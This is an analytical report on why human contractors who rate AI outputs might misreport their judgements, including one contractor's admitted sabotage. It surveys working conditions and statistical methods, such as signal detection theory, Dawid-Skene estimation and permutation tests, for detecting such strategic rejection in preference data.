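A pay rule can reward lying without anyone exploiting it, but at least one contractor has admitted to deliberate misreporting, for reasons unrelated to pay. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, quotes an unnamed contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies. The contractor sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the models' training, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. They had felt guilty about the work at first. In a longer version of the quotation, in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, they add that it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse".

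Choosing the worst output deliberately is strategic rejection, since the contractor rejected better outputs to influence the model. The random choices were only careless.

The only evidence for this is the contractor's own account. Nobody compared the ratings with an expert's or measured their effect on a model. The contractor doubted that the ratings made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. That is probably right, because one rater among hundreds barely changes the fitted scores.

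A rater who always picked at random on half the pairs and chose the worse output on the rest would be right on only about a quarter of golden questions with clear answers. The contractor must therefore have rated this way only occasionally, recognized the golden questions, or worked on projects with few of them.

The documents Cox obtained describe how reviewers look for a different kind of misconduct, contractors using AI to do their work. The signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Reviewers are not allowed to use detection software or tell contractors what made them suspicious. One contractor called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using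 them. A saboteur who worked at a normal speed and wrote in their own words would show none of these signs of AI use.

Requiring raters to explain their ratings is probably a better obstacle to strategic rejection. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI contractors who read a real user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. A rater who favors the worst response has to defend that choice in writing, where a reviewer can read it.

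The Project Lily guidelines include instructions for contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to discourage it from presenting itself as human. A rater who enjoys a flattering answer but marks it down is therefore following instructions.

We can't estimate how common sabotage is from one contractor's admission. Mercor alone hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. The company told Mint that many of its experts feel a responsibility to pass on their knowledge and make the models' outputs accurate. Checking the labels would provide better evidence than either the company's statement or the contractor's confession.

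### Time limits, unclear metrics and suspensions

Most raters probably think more about keeping their work than about sabotage. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it through social media and worker networks. The union campaigns for better conditions, so dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond. The sample also includes people who rate search results or check online content for safety, so the results don't describe preference labelling specifically.

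| Survey result | Share |
|---|---|
| Found the metrics for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear | 86% |
| Had to meet an average estimated time for tasks | 69% |
| Had experienced a suspension | 31% |
| Received no pay while suspended, among those suspended | 88% |
| Believed they were training AI to replace their own job | 36% |

More than half of the workers whose tasks had estimated times thought the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. A rater for the vendor Telus described getting five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, and being paid for five minutes even if the check took ten. On some Outlier projects, a task expired if it ran past its time limit, and the worker earned nothing for it.

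The verdict that a short time limit favors varies from case to case. Suppose a rater has five minutes to check an answer that makes ten factual claims, and each claim takes a minute to check. If 30% of answers contain one false claim, the rater will find about half of the false claims on average. A rater who rejects the answers where they find a mistake and accepts the rest will be right about 85% of the time. One GlobalLogic worker in the report said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy, with instructions that didn't cover many of the responses they saw.

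When this rater finds no mistake, the answer has an 82% chance of being entirely correct. If the vendor penalizes a missed error five times as heavily as a wrong rejection, the rater should accept only answers that are at least 83% likely to be correct. The rater therefore does best by rejecting every answer, including those in which they found nothing wrong. But if a rejection needs a written explanation within the same five minutes, the rater may accept every answer. The survey didn't cover which verdict workers favored under pressure, so it can't be used to determine whether they wrongly accept or wrongly reject more often.

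Some raters can skip a task instead of giving a false label. More than 60% of workers at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else because they had too little time. As a result, fewer raters judge the long and difficult answers.

Unclear metrics make it harder for raters to work out which verdict is safest, and may lead them to guess what a reviewer wants. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said a reviewer with no such expertise had marked down their work. Managers advised contractors to raise their average by doing more good work rather than appealing, because handling appeals properly took too much labor. A contractor in that position has good reason to give the answer a reviewer expects next time, even if the contractor thinks it is wrong.

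The Turkish news site Bianet reported similar pressures in 2026. A communications expert it calls Victoria said that a client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that contractors lost their pay if they went over. Her colleagues worried that one poorly rated task could end their access to the work. Bianet also reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle complaints that included unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring. None of the complaints in the report concern the accuracy of ratings.

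Outlier closed R's account without telling him what he had done wrong, and a worker in the union's survey said people lost their jobs at random, however well they worked. Raters who believe this have less reason to be honest or to please reviewers. Their main remaining incentive is to finish quickly, which makes the verdict that takes less work the most attractive.

### Raters who may be training their replacement

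Google's raters described similar time pressure in a September 2025 Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, which drew on interviews with ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Google's AI products. One of them had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. The sociologist Casilli (2025) reproduces the article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

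Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a statement in which Google disputed how much the raters influence its AI. The company said their feedback helps it measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is true of all their work, a rater who rejects a good answer makes Google's measurements less accurate but doesn't directly train a model to avoid such answers.

A week later, WIRED reported that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was also using its raters to train a Google system to rate responses automatically, with the aim of replacing the raters. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes the passage. Google's reply there, that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, doesn't address the automatic rater.

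Both accounts could be true. An automatic rater trained on human verdicts would act as a reward model if Google used its scores to train Gemini, but the quoted passage doesn't establish that Google does.

Raters who expect an automatic system to replace them have a motive to give it bad labels, but each one who does so risks dismissal for a delay that would benefit the whole team. The system seems more likely to learn habits that raters developed for other reasons. If raters rejected long answers because they couldn't check them in ten minutes, an automatic rater could learn to mark down long answers even though it has no such deadline. Giving raters more time later wouldn't correct the system unless the developer also retrained it on new labels.

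Raters who notice a pay rule that rewards bad labels may find it hard to warn anyone. Fortune (2025) reported on a complaint involving the leader of a team of Google "super-raters". He said that GlobalLogic introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions. More than 200 people later lost their jobs at GlobalLogic after demanding better pay and conditions and trying to unionize, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. These disputes were about employment rather than false ratings, but they could also discourage raters from reporting such a rule.

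### From incentives to effects on a model

The accounts from Outlier document incentives to falsely report failures, and Cox's contractor admits to choosing bad outputs. None of these accounts measures the labels' effect on a reward model.

Nie and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of verified and unverified examples, and found the verified ones much more useful. In the later rounds, models trained on unverified examples did no better than chance. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false claims of failure, because the unverified data also included statements that the original model had labelled correctly and that nobody had checked. The trained models also classified statements, whereas a reward model scores outputs.

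A company that pays contractors for each failure they report could test whether this changes their judgments. It could randomly split contractors into two groups, have both judge the same expert-checked solutions, and pay one group by the hour and the other for each reported failure. It could then train a reward model on each group's labels and test how often each model ranks a flawed solution above a correct one.

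## Statistical tests for strategic rejection

Developers who never randomized pay or audits can still search their raters' recorded verdicts for signs of strategic rejection. A rater's accuracy on golden questions, the most common summary of those verdicts, is a poor guide because it mixes how well the rater tells good outputs from bad ones with how readily the rater rejects when unsure.

### Telling strictness from skill

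Suppose two raters judge the same 100 golden questions, which contain 60 good outputs and 40 bad ones.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 45 of 60 (75%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Bad outputs accepted | 4 of 40 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Accuracy | 81% | 84% |
| Skill (d′) | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Reject bias (c) | +0.30 | −0.30 |

The raters look almost equally accurate, but A wrongly rejects 15 good outputs and B only 6. Accuracy also depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. With 40 good outputs and 60 bad ones, A would be 84% accurate and B 81% if their acceptance rates for each type stayed the same.

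The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made under uncertainty. The theory assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of its quality. Impressions of good outputs follow one bell curve, and impressions of bad outputs follow another with the same spread and a lower average. The rater accepts an output if the impression is above some cutoff. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the averages, is c:

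d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of good outputs that the rater accepts, F is the share of bad outputs that the rater accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For A, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is 1.956 and c is 0.304. A positive c means that the rater leans towards rejection.

The formulas fail if a rater accepts every good output, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each number of acceptances and 1 to each total, so 60 out of 60 becomes 60.5 out of 61. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies this correction to language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

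When 60% of outputs are good, a rater with this level of skill makes the fewest mistakes at a c of about −0.21, so a developer shouldn't expect the best raters to have a c of zero. If the raters know this 60% rate, A's cutoff means accepting only outputs that are at least 73% likely to be good, while B's means accepting any that are at least 45% likely to be good. A's cutoff would be the best policy for a rater for whom a wrong acceptance is 2.7 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

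Incentives should mainly affect c, the rater's cutoff. According to *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), changing the payoffs in experiments with people moves the cutoff without changing how well participants perceive the difference. But honest raters also vary in strictness. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) suggests that an annotator with a legal background may be stricter about compliance than one with a marketing background, yet similar on other criteria. A developer should therefore calculate c separately for each criterion and compare raters with similar backgrounds.

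An analyst who relies on a single figure for c can also miss a trait that a rater is targeting. Suppose 12 of the 60 good outputs candidly admit uncertainty, and A's 15 wrong rejections include 10 of these 12 but only 5 of the other 48. A would then be about as strict as most raters in general but very strict with candid outputs.

In pairwise data, a developer can measure a bias against a trait such as candor in much the same way. H becomes the rate at which the rater chooses the candid response when it is better, and F the rate at which the rater chooses it when it is worse. A rater with a high c often rejects candid responses, whether or not they are better.

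### Error rates when nobody knows the answer

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. They were interested in mistakes in patient records, but the method also works for accept/reject labels when several raters judge each output:

1. Estimate the probability that each output is good from the share of raters who accepted it.
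2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often each rater accepts good outputs and bad ones.
3. Use the raters' estimated rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The result can overturn a majority vote. Suppose 60% of outputs are good, and two strict raters each accept 60% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. Both reject an output that a third rater accepts, and this third rater, like A, accepts 75% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. The odds that the output is good are 1.5 × (0.40/0.95)² × (0.75/0.10), or about 2 to 1. The two rejections are weak evidence because the strict raters also reject 40% of good outputs.

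This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is least likely when they share an incentive. If four out of five raters reject good candid answers to please the same reviewer, the method will probably classify those answers as bad and count the fifth rater's honest acceptances as errors. Golden questions can reveal the problem, provided the developer established the correct answers independently of the raters.

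Many preference datasets can't support the method. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists only one annotator per prompt for both HH, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people. The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. But its annotators reported personal opinions, so there is no single true answer to estimate, and the method would treat a minority opinion as a mistake.

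### Screening thousands of raters

Suppose honest raters wrongly reject 10% of good outputs. We would expect an honest rater to reject 6 out of 60 good outputs, with a standard error of √(60 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 2.3. Rater A's 15 wrong rejections are 3.9 standard errors above the expected 6.

The exact binomial probability of a result at least this extreme is about 1 in 1,500. A bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate for such small counts, gives less than 1 in 10,000. For a single rater whom the developer already had reason to suspect, the result would be strong evidence of unusual strictness. But in a pool of 5,000 honest raters, about three would have a result at least this extreme by chance.

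With a looser cutoff of 11 or more wrong rejections, roughly two standard errors above average, the developer would investigate about 170 of the 5,000 honest raters. To have less than a 5% chance of flagging anyone honest, the developer would have to raise the cutoff to 19, and would then miss A.

The problem is worse when honest raters differ in strictness. Suppose half of them wrongly reject 5% of good outputs and the other half reject 15%. The average is still 10%, but about 73 of the 5,000 raters, rather than three, will reject at least 15 good outputs.

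Testing flagged raters again on 60 new good outputs helps distinguish bad luck from a lasting pattern. A rater whose true rate of wrong rejection is 10% has only a 3.4% chance of rejecting 11 or more of the 60, compared with 91% for a rater whose true rate is 25%. But a second test can't distinguish strategic rejection from honest, consistent strictness, so failing twice justifies looking into a rater's incentives but not dismissing the rater.

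### How often honest people contradict themselves

Golden questions usually have clear answers, but ordinary preference judgements are much less stable, even when raters gain nothing by misreporting. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal details about them. Ten participants returned three days later to judge the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

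Participants repeated their choice 73.9% of the time if they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this gap could be due to chance. The overall repeat rate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 79%.

If each person had a settled preference in every pair and reported it with probability p, independently each time, they would give the same verdict twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. In this simple model, about one verdict in five goes against the person's preference, even with no incentive to misreport it.

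Strategic rejection can be hard to detect against this much noise. Suppose an incentive leads raters to reverse their verdict in 10% of pairs. The share of verdicts that match their settled preferences falls from 80% to 74%. By a standard calculation, a developer would need about 770 pairs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The developer would also have to know what the settled preferences were.

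#### Four kinds of recorded answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories and suggest a different treatment for each. In each of their examples, one person scored the same exchange with a chatbot more than once, on a scale up to 100.

| Category | What the rater did | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answered without having an opinion | Scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
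| Constructed preference | Formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind | Scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misread the task or found it confusing | Scored an answer that only repeated the prompt 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Reported a real opinion, perhaps a loosely held one | Scored an answer that condemned leaders of insurrections 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

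In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. This classification depends partly on the researchers' judgement of whether an exchange gave people anything to have an opinion about.

Strategic rejection doesn't fit any of the four categories. Strategic raters can be perfectly consistent, so a developer who uses these categories could mistake the raters' rejections for genuine preferences and train on them.

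#### What filtering removes

Dropping inconsistent raters can shift scores in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of human ratings of how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. This is why the filter described earlier, which reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, raised the average harm score.

The stricter verdicts may not be better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Part of the relationship between consistency and strictness may come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't contradict themselves by much.

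Filtering out inconsistent raters can also remove a genuine opinion that they share. Suppose five consistent and five inconsistent raters judge whether a prompt is harmful. Four of the consistent raters call it harmful, while the fifth and all the inconsistent raters call it harmless. The full group votes six to four that the prompt is harmless, but after filtering, the vote is four to one that it is harmful. If the inconsistent raters had each flipped a coin, the chance of all five calling the prompt harmless would have been 1 in 32. They may well share a genuine opinion about this prompt, even if they are unreliable about others.

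Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits did little to predict who was inconsistent, so their filter probably didn't remove one recognizable social group. It could still remove people with mixed feelings about difficult cases. Filters based on agreement are riskier for minorities, because they remove people for disagreeing even if they never contradict themselves.

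### Connecting rejections to what the rater gains

A high rejection rate is evidence of strategic rejection when it varies with the rater's interests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar distinction. Outsiders can find a pattern in a trained model's outputs, but testing where it came from requires data on individual raters or a controlled annotation experiment.

A developer can begin with existing records. For example, contractors who are paid only for reporting model failures have the most to gain from a false report near the deadline, so the developer could compare how often they reject good outputs early and late in the session. Because fatigue might also increase later errors, the developer should make the same comparison for contractors paid by the hour. If the two groups are otherwise similar, a larger rise in errors among those paid for failures would suggest that the pay rule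 contributes to it.

Randomly changing pay or audits gives stronger evidence, and d′ and c help interpret the result. Suppose a group of raters, like B, accepts 90% of good outputs and 25% of bad ones. If a new penalty for wrong acceptances reduces these rates to 75% and 10%, c rises from −0.30 to +0.30 and d′ stays at 1.96, as we would expect if the penalty made the raters more cautious. If they instead accept 75% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, d′ falls to 0.93, and carelessness or confusion is a better explanation.

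A change in audits can also alter what raters honestly believe. *Represented but misread* varied a sentence telling the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-generated, to shift their bias without changing their skill. Raters who learn that auditors mostly check acceptances may likewise conclude that most outputs are bad. To limit this effect, the developer can give both groups the same information about how many outputs are good.

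If raters were randomly assigned to the new penalty, the developer can use a permutation test. When ten of 20 raters face the penalty, there are 184,756 ways to choose those ten. The developer calculates the difference in c between the two groups for every possible choice, or for a large random sample of them. If fewer than 5% give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This method counts each rater once, however many labels they supplied, so it doesn't treat hundreds of verdicts from one person as independent evidence.

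#### A test for raters who compete with authors

Reshuffling can also reveal whether people mark down their rivals. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh consider students who rank one another's work while their own work competes for a place in the final order. Honest reviewers should give the same ranking whichever piece of work happens to be theirs. The test checks this in four steps:

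1. For each reviewer, find the final position of their own work and subtract the position it would have had, on average, if they had ranked the others at random.
2. Add up these differences. A low total means that reviewers' rankings helped their own work.
3. Randomly reassign the authorship of the work many times, never making anyone the author of something they reviewed, and recalculate the total each time.
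4. Report strategic behavior if the real total is lower than nearly all of the reshuffled ones.

With a 5% cutoff, the test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, no matter how the reviewers' rankings are combined. This guarantee holds only if the organizers assign work to reviewers at random and honest reviewers' errors are unrelated to what they wrote themselves.

To see how well the test detects cheating, the researchers had 55 students at Carnegie Mellon University play a ranking game over five rounds. Each student had a value from 1 to 20 and ranked four other players whose values they could see. The researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings to improve their own position. The students played against honest bots for the first four rounds and against one another in the last.

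By the fourth round, nearly all players had learned to rank their closest rivals last. For example, a player worth 10 who ranked players worth 16, 12, 7 and 2 would put them in the order 2, 16, 7, 12, from first to last. The table shows how often the test detected manipulation in random groups of 20 students. In one version, the researchers also supplied the true ranking, so they could calculate each student's effect as if everyone else had been honest.

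| Version of the test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the true ranking | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| With the students' rankings only | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

Without the true ranking, the test was often no better than a rule that reported manipulation at random 5% of the time. The test can detect only manipulation that succeeds, and in the first round half of the students reversed the correct order, which didn't help them. The low figure for round five seems to come from an unlucky assignment of players to reviewers. In simulations with many different assignments, the version with the true ranking detected manipulation in that round much more often than chance.

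The test applies to preference data only when raters have a stake in particular outputs, as when experts write reference answers and also rank their colleagues' answers. A developer would have to assign answers to raters at random and have people with no stake rank some of them. Volunteers on X choose which notes to rate, so the test's guarantee against false alarms wouldn't hold for their ratings. The test also detects cheating only in the group as a whole. This protects individuals from accusation, but it also means the developer can't tell who cheated.

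Ranking tests address a weakness of measures such as c. Raters who compete can score good rivals lower and poor ones higher without changing their overall rejection rate.

### Checks that developers already use

In routine checks, developers mostly look for inattention. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. A vendor paid the annotators by the hour, at $28 to $90 depending on their country and education, so they earned nothing extra for choosing one response over another. They were told to give their own opinion and ignore what the company might value.

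Each annotator first completed ten training tasks. Attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt, made up 9.4% of the tasks in this phase. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, for example, the other responses might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. The organizers removed anyone who failed two or more tests. Each group of 500 annotators could move on only after passing at least 85% of its tests overall.

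At that rate, an annotator would see about one attention test in ten tasks, so few people could have failed two during training. The tests also can't reveal strategic rejection because they are too easy. A rater who rejects candid answers to please a reviewer could still easily choose an essay over a recipe.

Annotators also explained their choices in writing, for every turn of a conversation during training and for 28% of annotations afterwards. Auditors graded samples of these explanations. The organizers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them. In total, they removed more than 350 annotators for failing multiple quality or performance checks.

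Written explanations won't always expose a false verdict, because most good answers have some flaw that a rater can cite. The auditors graded the quality of the explanation, and a skilled writer could explain a dishonest choice well. A developer could look for strategic rejection in these explanations by checking whether a rater criticizes a trait in the answers they reject but overlooks it in the ones they choose.

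#### What raters read before they reject

Reading behavior is another kind of evidence. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded it in *Tracing How Annotators Think* by blurring the on-screen text so that participants had to move the mouse over words to read them. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific to judge 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH data, with three people judging each pair.

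Participants skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected response and 15.6 in the chosen one, mostly near the end. People often seem to decide that a response is worse before finishing it. Participants went back to the chosen response in 38.4% of trials and to the rejected one in 25.4%. Nobody in the study earned more by rejecting a particular response, so these figures describe ordinary rejection.

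A developer therefore can't treat a rater's failure to finish reading a response as a sign of dishonesty. Some honest errors may occur because the response improves after the point where the rater stopped. Pairs of raters who agreed had read about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed, so skipping text didn't predict disagreement either.

A strategic rater who reads a response carefully, likes it and then rejects it might leave a different trace in the reading data, by paying close attention to the rejected response and looking at it last before the verdict. But among participants who reread any of the text, 26% didn't look last at the response they chose, so many honest raters would leave a similar trace. A rater who rejects to save time would probably skip most of the text, as would an honest rater who sees a serious mistake in the first line. Reading data would be more useful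 in an experiment that randomly varies pay. A developer could then see whether raters paid for rejections read less before rejecting, or read just as much and reached a different verdict.
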